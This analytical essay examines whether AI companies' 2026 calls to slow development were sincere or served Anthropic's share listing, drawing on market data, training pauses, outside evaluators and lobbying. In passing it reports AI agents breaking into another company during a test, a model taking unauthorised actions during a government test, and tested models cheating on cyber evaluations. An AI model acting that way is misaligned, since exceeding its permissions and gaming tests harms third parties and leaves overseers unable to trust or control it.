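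OpenAI's listing was therefore not imminent when Altman told Fortune, in an interview published on 12 September, that going public now would be "ill-advised". *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) reports that this pushed the listing back to at least 2027. Safety may have been part of the reason, as OpenAI said, but the earlier reports suggest that a delay was likely anyway. Many AI and infrastructure companies had also moved their listings to 2027 by late November, so Altman could probably have explained the delay without mentioning safety.

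On Monday 14 September, the first trading day after the essay, AI-related shares fell around the world. Randall attributes the fall to fear that an industry-wide slowdown would hurt AI-related companies and discourage people from adopting AI. Investors evidently gave more weight to slower growth than to lower risk. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares, and a slowdown that reduces a chipmaker's orders could still benefit the AI company that would have placed them.

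Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, did not think investors would necessarily hold the slowdown call against the companies. He said they might if the executives were "genuine" and gave up listing shares, buying computing power and training new models, but "that's not what they're saying". Luria thought investors could ignore the call because they did not expect it to change much. That expectation protects share prices from the fear of slow growth, but it also gives investors little reason to think the companies have become safer.

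In the week of the essay, people familiar with Anthropic's plans said the company might raise as much as $100 billion at a valuation of around $2 trillion, and that Nvidia might invest up to $10 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter figures then disappointed people, and by late October, Parekh reports, some investors were discussing a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion. Mowshowitz says Anthropic's estimated value on prediction markets fell by about 4% on the third-quarter news, and thinks it would have fallen further if traders had not already known about the difficult quarter.

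Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares that staff and noteholders could still receive. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, describes strong demand and reports that the company set aside up to 20% of the shares for ordinary savers. The sale initially raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), more than any previous listing. The total reached $93.5 billion after the banks used their option to buy more shares.

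Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Within about half an hour the price had fallen to around $97. The shares closed at $97.17, 17% above the IPO price, on a day when the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*, 2026). American indexes were at their lowest for seven months (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

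Most of that gain disappeared the next day. Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) gives a price of $87.28, down about 10% from the day before and 5% above what the first buyers had paid. The company was then worth about 40 times its sales over the previous year.

The investors Reuters quoted talked about growth and the mood of the market. Robert Pavlik of Dakota Wealth said that investors saw nothing inherently wrong with Anthropic and were "just skeptical of this market". Kaush Amin of US Bank Asset Management recommended patience because the valuation "assumes years of rapid growth". Others mentioned the sector's high spending and the sharp swings in SpaceX's shares after its listing. None mentioned safety as a worry or an attraction. The bank Needham was more optimistic and set a target of $150, according to Dina (2026), in *‘An important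 barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*.

A benefit from the September call could still be hidden in these prices. The shares moved by about 10% or more on each of their first two days for reasons unrelated to pacing, so nobody could pick out a 5% effect from the call. An effect that size would have been worth $4.7 billion to Anthropic, so the executives could have had a strong financial motive that would never show up in the market data.

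OpenAI is still private but has indicated that it may go public in 2027. If it does, its prospectus will show what happened to its training costs after September 2026, which would be the first proper test of the argument about accounts.

### What the dates can show about motive

Critics find it suspicious that Amodei published the essay ten weeks before his company sold shares. But Anthropic was preparing to list from June to November, so anything it said about safety in those months came shortly before a listing. The events Amodei gave as his reasons, the Hugging Face break-in and the faster progress since about the summer, fell in the same months. Someone simply alarmed by them would probably have written at about the same time.

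The listing motive also does not apply equally to the four leaders who backed slower development on 12 September. SpaceX had gone public in June, and Google has been listed for more than twenty years. Musk and Hassabis may have cared about their companies' share prices, but neither had a first sale to prepare for. Altman announced the same day that OpenAI would wait to go public. Of the four, only Amodei led a company that was about to sell shares to the public for the first time.

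If the call was only meant to help that sale, Amodei could have dropped the subject afterwards. Instead, he published a longer and more demanding essay on 30 November, 11 days after trading began. This counts somewhat in his favour, but it would count for more if Anthropic's people had already sold their shares. Dina reports that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, so most of their wealth still depended on the share price when the second essay came out.

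Parekh counts 22 banks working on Anthropic's listing. Their correspondence with the company in the weeks before the essay would be much better evidence than the essay's timing. The charge about the listing would be largely proved if a banker suggested the essay or its date, and very hard to maintain if the bankers asked Amodei to wait until the shares were sold.

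## Whether the companies' conduct fits the charge

Without the bankers' letters, the best evidence of motive is what the companies did. Much of it is consistent with both worry and self-interest. Either motive would lead a company to fix a security hole, for instance, because a thief who copied its model would hurt the business as well as the public.

The economist Michael Spence studied a similar problem in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers can't see how able an applicant is. A degree can still be evidence of ability, even if the student learned nothing useful, as long as studying is so much harder for less able people that the higher wage isn't worth the effort to them. Economists call such a degree a costly signal.

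A company that cares only about profit will take a safety step if its own gains, including reputation, staff loyalty and fewer accidents, exceed the cost. A company worried about safety also counts the benefit to everyone else. Suppose either company would gain $2 billion from a step, and the worried one values the public's extra safety at another $3 billion. Both will take the step if it costs $1 billion, and neither will if it costs $6 billion. If it costs $4 billion, only the worried company will take it, so taking the step is evidence of worry only in that case.

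A company's action is stronger evidence of worry the less likely a self-interested company would be to take it. Suppose a reader thinks the two kinds of company are equally likely. If a worried company would take some step 80% of the time and a self-interested one 60% of the time, seeing that step raises the chance that the company is worried from 50% to 57%. If the self-interested company would take it only 10% of the time, the chance rises to 89%. Real companies have both motives, so it is more useful to ask how much profit their managers will give up.

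### The pauses in the summer

On 7 August, OpenAI stopped work on its unreleased model Astra wherever that work fell short of stricter security rules. It feared Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's own safety framework. On 18 August, it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for the models it planned to release next. Smaller runs continued while the largest planned one stayed on hold, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, adds that the company shifted resources towards safety.

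The new precautions were expensive. OpenAI estimated that monitoring would add about 20% to the computing power that the monitored work used. Liu Xiaojie (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, points out that the company was already under commercial pressure. Its revenue grew by 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and some shareholders were disappointed that it was not catching up with Anthropic. Altman said that a new model would still arrive soon and that the pause would delay later ones. Yang Chen reported in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* that nobody at OpenAI would estimate how long that delay would be.

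A company interested only in profit might have paused too. OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company during a test, and its researchers took about a week to notice. Jakub Pachocki admitted that OpenAI had monitoring tools that could have caught the agents but had not used them on that test, because it underestimated the system. Another break-in could have driven customers away. OpenAI was also losing safety staff, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*).

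Cailian Press' *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026) described the announcement as the latest American fashion for showing off a model's abilities. Liu quotes internet users who wondered whether laboratories would start blaming safety for training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders can't easily tell a safety pause from a failed run, but a company would not need to spend an extra fifth on monitored computing just to make an excuse. The August pause is therefore slight evidence of sincerity, and it fits badly with the claim that slowing down was a way to cut costs.

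Anthropic took the opposite position that month. On 14 August it published a 186-page report and said it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there. Four weeks later Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. He cited the Hugging Face break-in, public since July, and faster progress since about the summer, neither of which was new in September. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic thought its safeguards were adequate for present models but not for the next ones, though a critic can fairly ask why it stressed the reassuring position first.

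By the time Amodei's essay appeared, Anthropic had disclosed a pause of its own. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported on 2 September that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. The pause followed two incidents in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions, one of them during a test by the British government's AI Security Institute. If the pause began soon after the incidents, Anthropic was holding back some training while telling the public that it did not need to, which was not candid. But a pause cannot improve a company's reputation while nobody knows about it, so those undisclosed weeks are better evidence of real concern than a public announcement would have been.

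Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but said the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Adler co-founded one of the two non-profits that organised the July letter, so he spoke as a campaigner rather than a shareholder.

### The evaluators arrive

Anthropic promised on 12 September to admit embedded evaluators and kept the promise quickly, with a team from METR starting work 33 days later. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it is also working with SecureBio and Accenture and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR sent six people and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

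The promise was also easy to keep. An unfavorable finding could do the company real harm, so the better test is what the company lets evaluators say.

The first result came on 5 November, two weeks before the shares began trading. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A company might want that because it feared a race or because it was guarding trade secrets. The agreement did let METR disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether important findings depended on it, which is more than an ordinary contractor could usually disclose.

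METR's finding that AI had roughly doubled Anthropic's speed of improvement would worry safety campaigners but please shareholders, so Anthropic risked little by allowing its publication before the listing. If METR had concluded that Anthropic's safeguards were failing, and the company had let it publish that conclusion in the same fortnight, honouring the commitment would look much riskier.

### What Anthropic did in November

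In the November essay, Amodei listed several further steps Anthropic had taken without waiting for a law. The table gives a rough idea of what each costs and whether it would also benefit a company that cared only about profit.

| Step | Main cost | Would it pay on commercial grounds alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and fixing over 18,000 internal security issues | Staff time | Yes, because it protects the models from theft |
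| Pausing general releases of new frontier models until misuse filters improve | Delayed sales | Perhaps, if it prevents a scandal |
| Waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Two weeks of weaker AI help with research | Perhaps, for the publicity |
| Delaying pretraining of the next model by at least six weeks | Part of the lead over rivals | Only if investors, customers or officials reward it |
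| Moving more than 100 staff out of model-building teams | Slower progress while they are away | Probably not, apart from the security work |

The staff moves look like the most informative evidence. Parekh reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of people from three of its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and that a larger group, including several of its most senior capability leads, is now following them. A hundred people are only about 2% of the company, but these are among the hardest to replace. A firm that wanted good publicity could have hired more safety staff and left its model builders where they were. METR's team is also in a position to notice if the transfers happen only on paper.

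*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, six weeks would be half its lead. The lost sales are harder to estimate. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.2 billion between the second and third quarters. If the next model would bring in that much extra every quarter, a six-week delay would cost the company about $2.4 billion in sales.

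Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened on 30 November. The rise added more than $100 billion to the company's value. If the delay caused it, the company gained about forty times what the delay cost, so a company with no interest in safety would have done the same.

However, the share price is weaker evidence than it looks. Nolan also reports weekend rumours that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption, which could have excited investors whatever they thought of the delay. The price had already moved by about 10% or more in a day for unrelated reasons. Amodei's motive should also be judged by the reaction he expected when he made the decision, and the last time he had called for slower development, in September, AI shares had fallen around the world.

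The 14-day wait is the weakest of the more publicised steps. It is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants in law, 60 days, and safety researchers may use the new model in the meantime. The Straits Times attributed the gap to the pressure on laboratories to keep up. A sincere company in a prisoner's dilemma would do less alone than it asks of everyone, but a company that wanted to burden its rivals more than itself would also choose a short wait. An outsider can therefore infer almost nothing about Anthropic's sincerity from the length of the wait.

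Amodei describes all these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic can drop them if they become too expensive. An earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main set of safety rules, promised to halt further scaling or deployment if a model approached certain dangerous capabilities before adequate safeguards were ready. Anthropic abandoned that promise, and PC Gamer summarised its reasoning as the view that stopping was pointless while everyone else was "blazing ahead". That decision fits Anthropic's argument that no laboratory can usefully pause alone, but it is also a good reason to give voluntary promises less credit than promises that others can enforce.

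### New models after the call

The companies kept releasing better models throughout the autumn. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 the same month. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Within about a week, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newest model roughly matched it. Google DeepMind, whose chair had promised nothing specific in September, was the busiest. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

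These were large improvements. According to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's capabilities index, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. That gain took about two months, when at the average pace of the previous two years it would have taken more than four.

This part of the record fits the charge best. In the weeks when Anthropic was selling its shares, its call for slower development had no visible effect on what it offered customers. A company may spend months preparing a model, and much of the work on these probably came before the essay, so the releases don't show that Amodei was insincere. His definition of pacing also permits new models. Still, a worried company could have held back a finished model, and the leading companies mostly released theirs.

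Anthropic's later pause in general releases also cost less than it might have, because it came within three weeks of Fable 5.2, when the company had a model at the top of Epoch's index to sell. If the pause continues after a rival has clearly overtaken that model, it will become expensive and will be stronger evidence of motive.

Anthropic followed a similar pattern in June, releasing Claude Fable 5 within days of its paper on a coordinated slowdown. The Next Web reported that the model topped every major benchmark and blocked high-risk requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Anthropic lost some customers because of those blocks, but they restrict how people use a model, not how fast the company builds the next one.

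### Altman's October interview and the lobbying

Three weeks after endorsing Amodei's essay, Altman attacked Anthropic's approach in an interview with Politico. Ma Ju-young reported his remarks for Korean readers in AIPost on 5 October. Altman said he understood the view that AI is so dangerous that one San Francisco laboratory should hold it and decide how to share the benefits, but he called this a completely unacceptable trade. He said he would refuse a deal even if it guaranteed no large-scale hacking, misuse or fraud, because people would do far more good than harm with AI. He also raised the accusation of regulatory capture. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company's proposals covered only the most advanced models.

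The interview was less of a reversal than it sounds. Altman said he was not willing to accept a catastrophic loss of control, which was the main danger in Amodei's essay. Someone can want slower development for that reason and still want everyone to have access to the result. Wide access also suits OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT subscriptions to the public. The remarks are some evidence against a cartel, since they made a joint slowdown harder to arrange and gave Anthropic's critics a quotation.

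Lobbying is a confusing test, because different versions of the charge predict opposite behaviour. A company that wants rules to keep rivals out would lobby for them, while one that only wants to look safe would praise safety in public and resist binding rules.

OpenAI's history is closer to the second pattern. It opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and its president, Greg Brockman, was one of the largest early donors to Leading the Future, a political fund that technology investors and executives started in 2025 to back candidates opposed to strict AI laws. This weakens the claim that OpenAI wanted regulation as a barrier to competitors and supports the suspicion that it preferred safety measures to be voluntary. But Ma reports that by October the company had accepted a bill requiring outside evaluators, while still insisting on light regulation overall.

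Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The gift is equally consistent with sincere worry and with regulatory capture, and the amount is small for a company of Anthropic's size.

Anthropic's request for a government power to block models is more telling, because the company soon learned what such a power could do. On 12 June, two days after Amodei published his essay proposing it, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They were back on sale on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). If Anthropic had asked for strict rules only as a pose, it would have had good reason to stop after June, but Amodei asked again in November. However, he wanted a defined procedure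 for such decisions, which might leave Anthropic better protected than it was in June.

### The replies

Amodei answers the charge mainly by pointing to Anthropic's record. In the September essay he wrote that the company had tried to put "prudence over profit", and in November that it had given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points. The best-known example is its refusal to drop limits on military use. Anthropic expected this to cost it billions, more than most companies spend on their image. But a company may refuse to loosen limits on how customers use its models and still choose speed over caution in training them.

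Mowshowitz, who has followed Anthropic closely and often criticises it, writes that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term, and sometimes does not. At other times, he writes, circumstances force its decisions in ways that outsiders cannot easily see. This is a sensible warning against treating every sacrifice as voluntary, and the summer pauses may have been forced.

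Amodei's theory makes the costly-signal test harder to apply. Under his "Race to the Top", Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, gains recruits or customers because of it, and pushes other companies to copy it. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice had made them choose Anthropic. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about how much the practice matters.

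If the theory is right, good conduct is profitable. That might be excellent for safety, since even a cynical company would then behave well, but it also makes Anthropic's good conduct poor evidence of sincerity. Amodei cannot easily claim both that responsible practices win in the market and that adopting them proves a willingness to lose money. He could reply that Anthropic has to adopt a practice first, before anyone knows whether it will be profitable, and bears the loss if it is not.

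Venkatesh Rao's *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026) supports pacing on the grounds that it would bring AI sooner. Rao's thesis is that "slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The reasoning is presumably that accidents and the public reaction to them would delay AI more than care would. This helps answer the complaint that only a company with something to hide would want to slow down. But if Rao is right, pacing is also good business, so a company's support for it is even weaker evidence of its motives.

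Employees' support for a slowdown is also part of the defence. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* recommends the list of people who signed the July letter to anyone wondering whether the warnings are mostly marketing. Many signatories own shares in their employers, so they are not disinterested. Still, some of the signatures are hard to explain as attempts to protect the leading companies. Ilya Sutskever runs Safe Superintelligence, a start-up with good reason to dislike barriers to newcomers. Shengjia Zhao is chief scientist at Meta, whose chief executive later opposed a coordinated slowdown.

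People who have left the companies, or who never had a stake in them, are better witnesses to the danger. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the company's August pause and described pacing as giving laboratories "enough time" to reach a reasonable standard of safety, whether by choice or because they have to. Yoshua Bengio, a university researcher whose work helped create modern AI, signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause in March 2023, more than three years before Anthropic or OpenAI filed for a listing.

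Such people do not necessarily vouch for the companies. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety, spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. More than 100 people had gathered there to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. Coxon gave up a job at one of the world's most valuable companies, a greater sacrifice than any its executives have made to show their concern. His resignation is evidence that he sincerely believes in the danger, and he thinks Anthropic is adding to it.

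### Bootleggers and Baptists

Some laws have both sincere and self-interested supporters. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had reviewed regulations for the US government, gave the classic description in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the American South. Baptists supported it because they thought drinking on Sunday was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported it because it closed their legal competitors one day a week. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers had the money to help those politicians.

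Critics who show that a proposal would benefit its author give readers a reason to examine it carefully, but they still have to show what is wrong with it. Bootleggers' support for a ban on Sunday alcohol sales is not evidence of whether Sunday drinking does harm, and Anthropic's profits do not change how dangerous a swarm of hacking agents is.

Karpf and Mowshowitz both judge Amodei's proposals separately from the motives behind them. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but rejects the plan because he thinks good intentions are "easily warped in utterly predictable ways". Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's idea of good practice is "woefully inadequate" but supports Amodei on preserving liability and leaving states free to pass stronger laws.

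Motive matters more when the author of a proposal also supplies the evidence for it. Some evidence that agents act without permission comes from outside the companies. The AI Security Institute has reported unauthorised actions by both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and found that every model it tested for cyber skills cheated at least some of the time. The claim that AI is rapidly speeding up its own development depends much more on the companies' private data. METR's staff have seen that evidence at Anthropic, but the public has to trust their judgement and Anthropic's reasons for the redactions.

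Motive matters again when somebody drafts the rule, since two rules with the same purpose can benefit different people. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler described a well-known case in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981). American regulators could have limited how much sulphur a new power station released and let its owner choose how to meet the limit. Many owners would have switched to low-sulphur coal from the western states. Eastern producers of high-sulphur coal joined environmental groups in supporting a rule that, in effect, made new stations install expensive cleaning equipment whichever coal they burned, which gave owners less reason to switch. The environmentalists were sincere and the pollution was real, but the coal producers still got a rule that suited them.

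The equivalent details in Amodei's plan are the coverage threshold, the treatment of published models and the meaning of "near" the frontier. A legislator persuaded by the case for slowing down can still ask people outside the frontier companies to write those parts.
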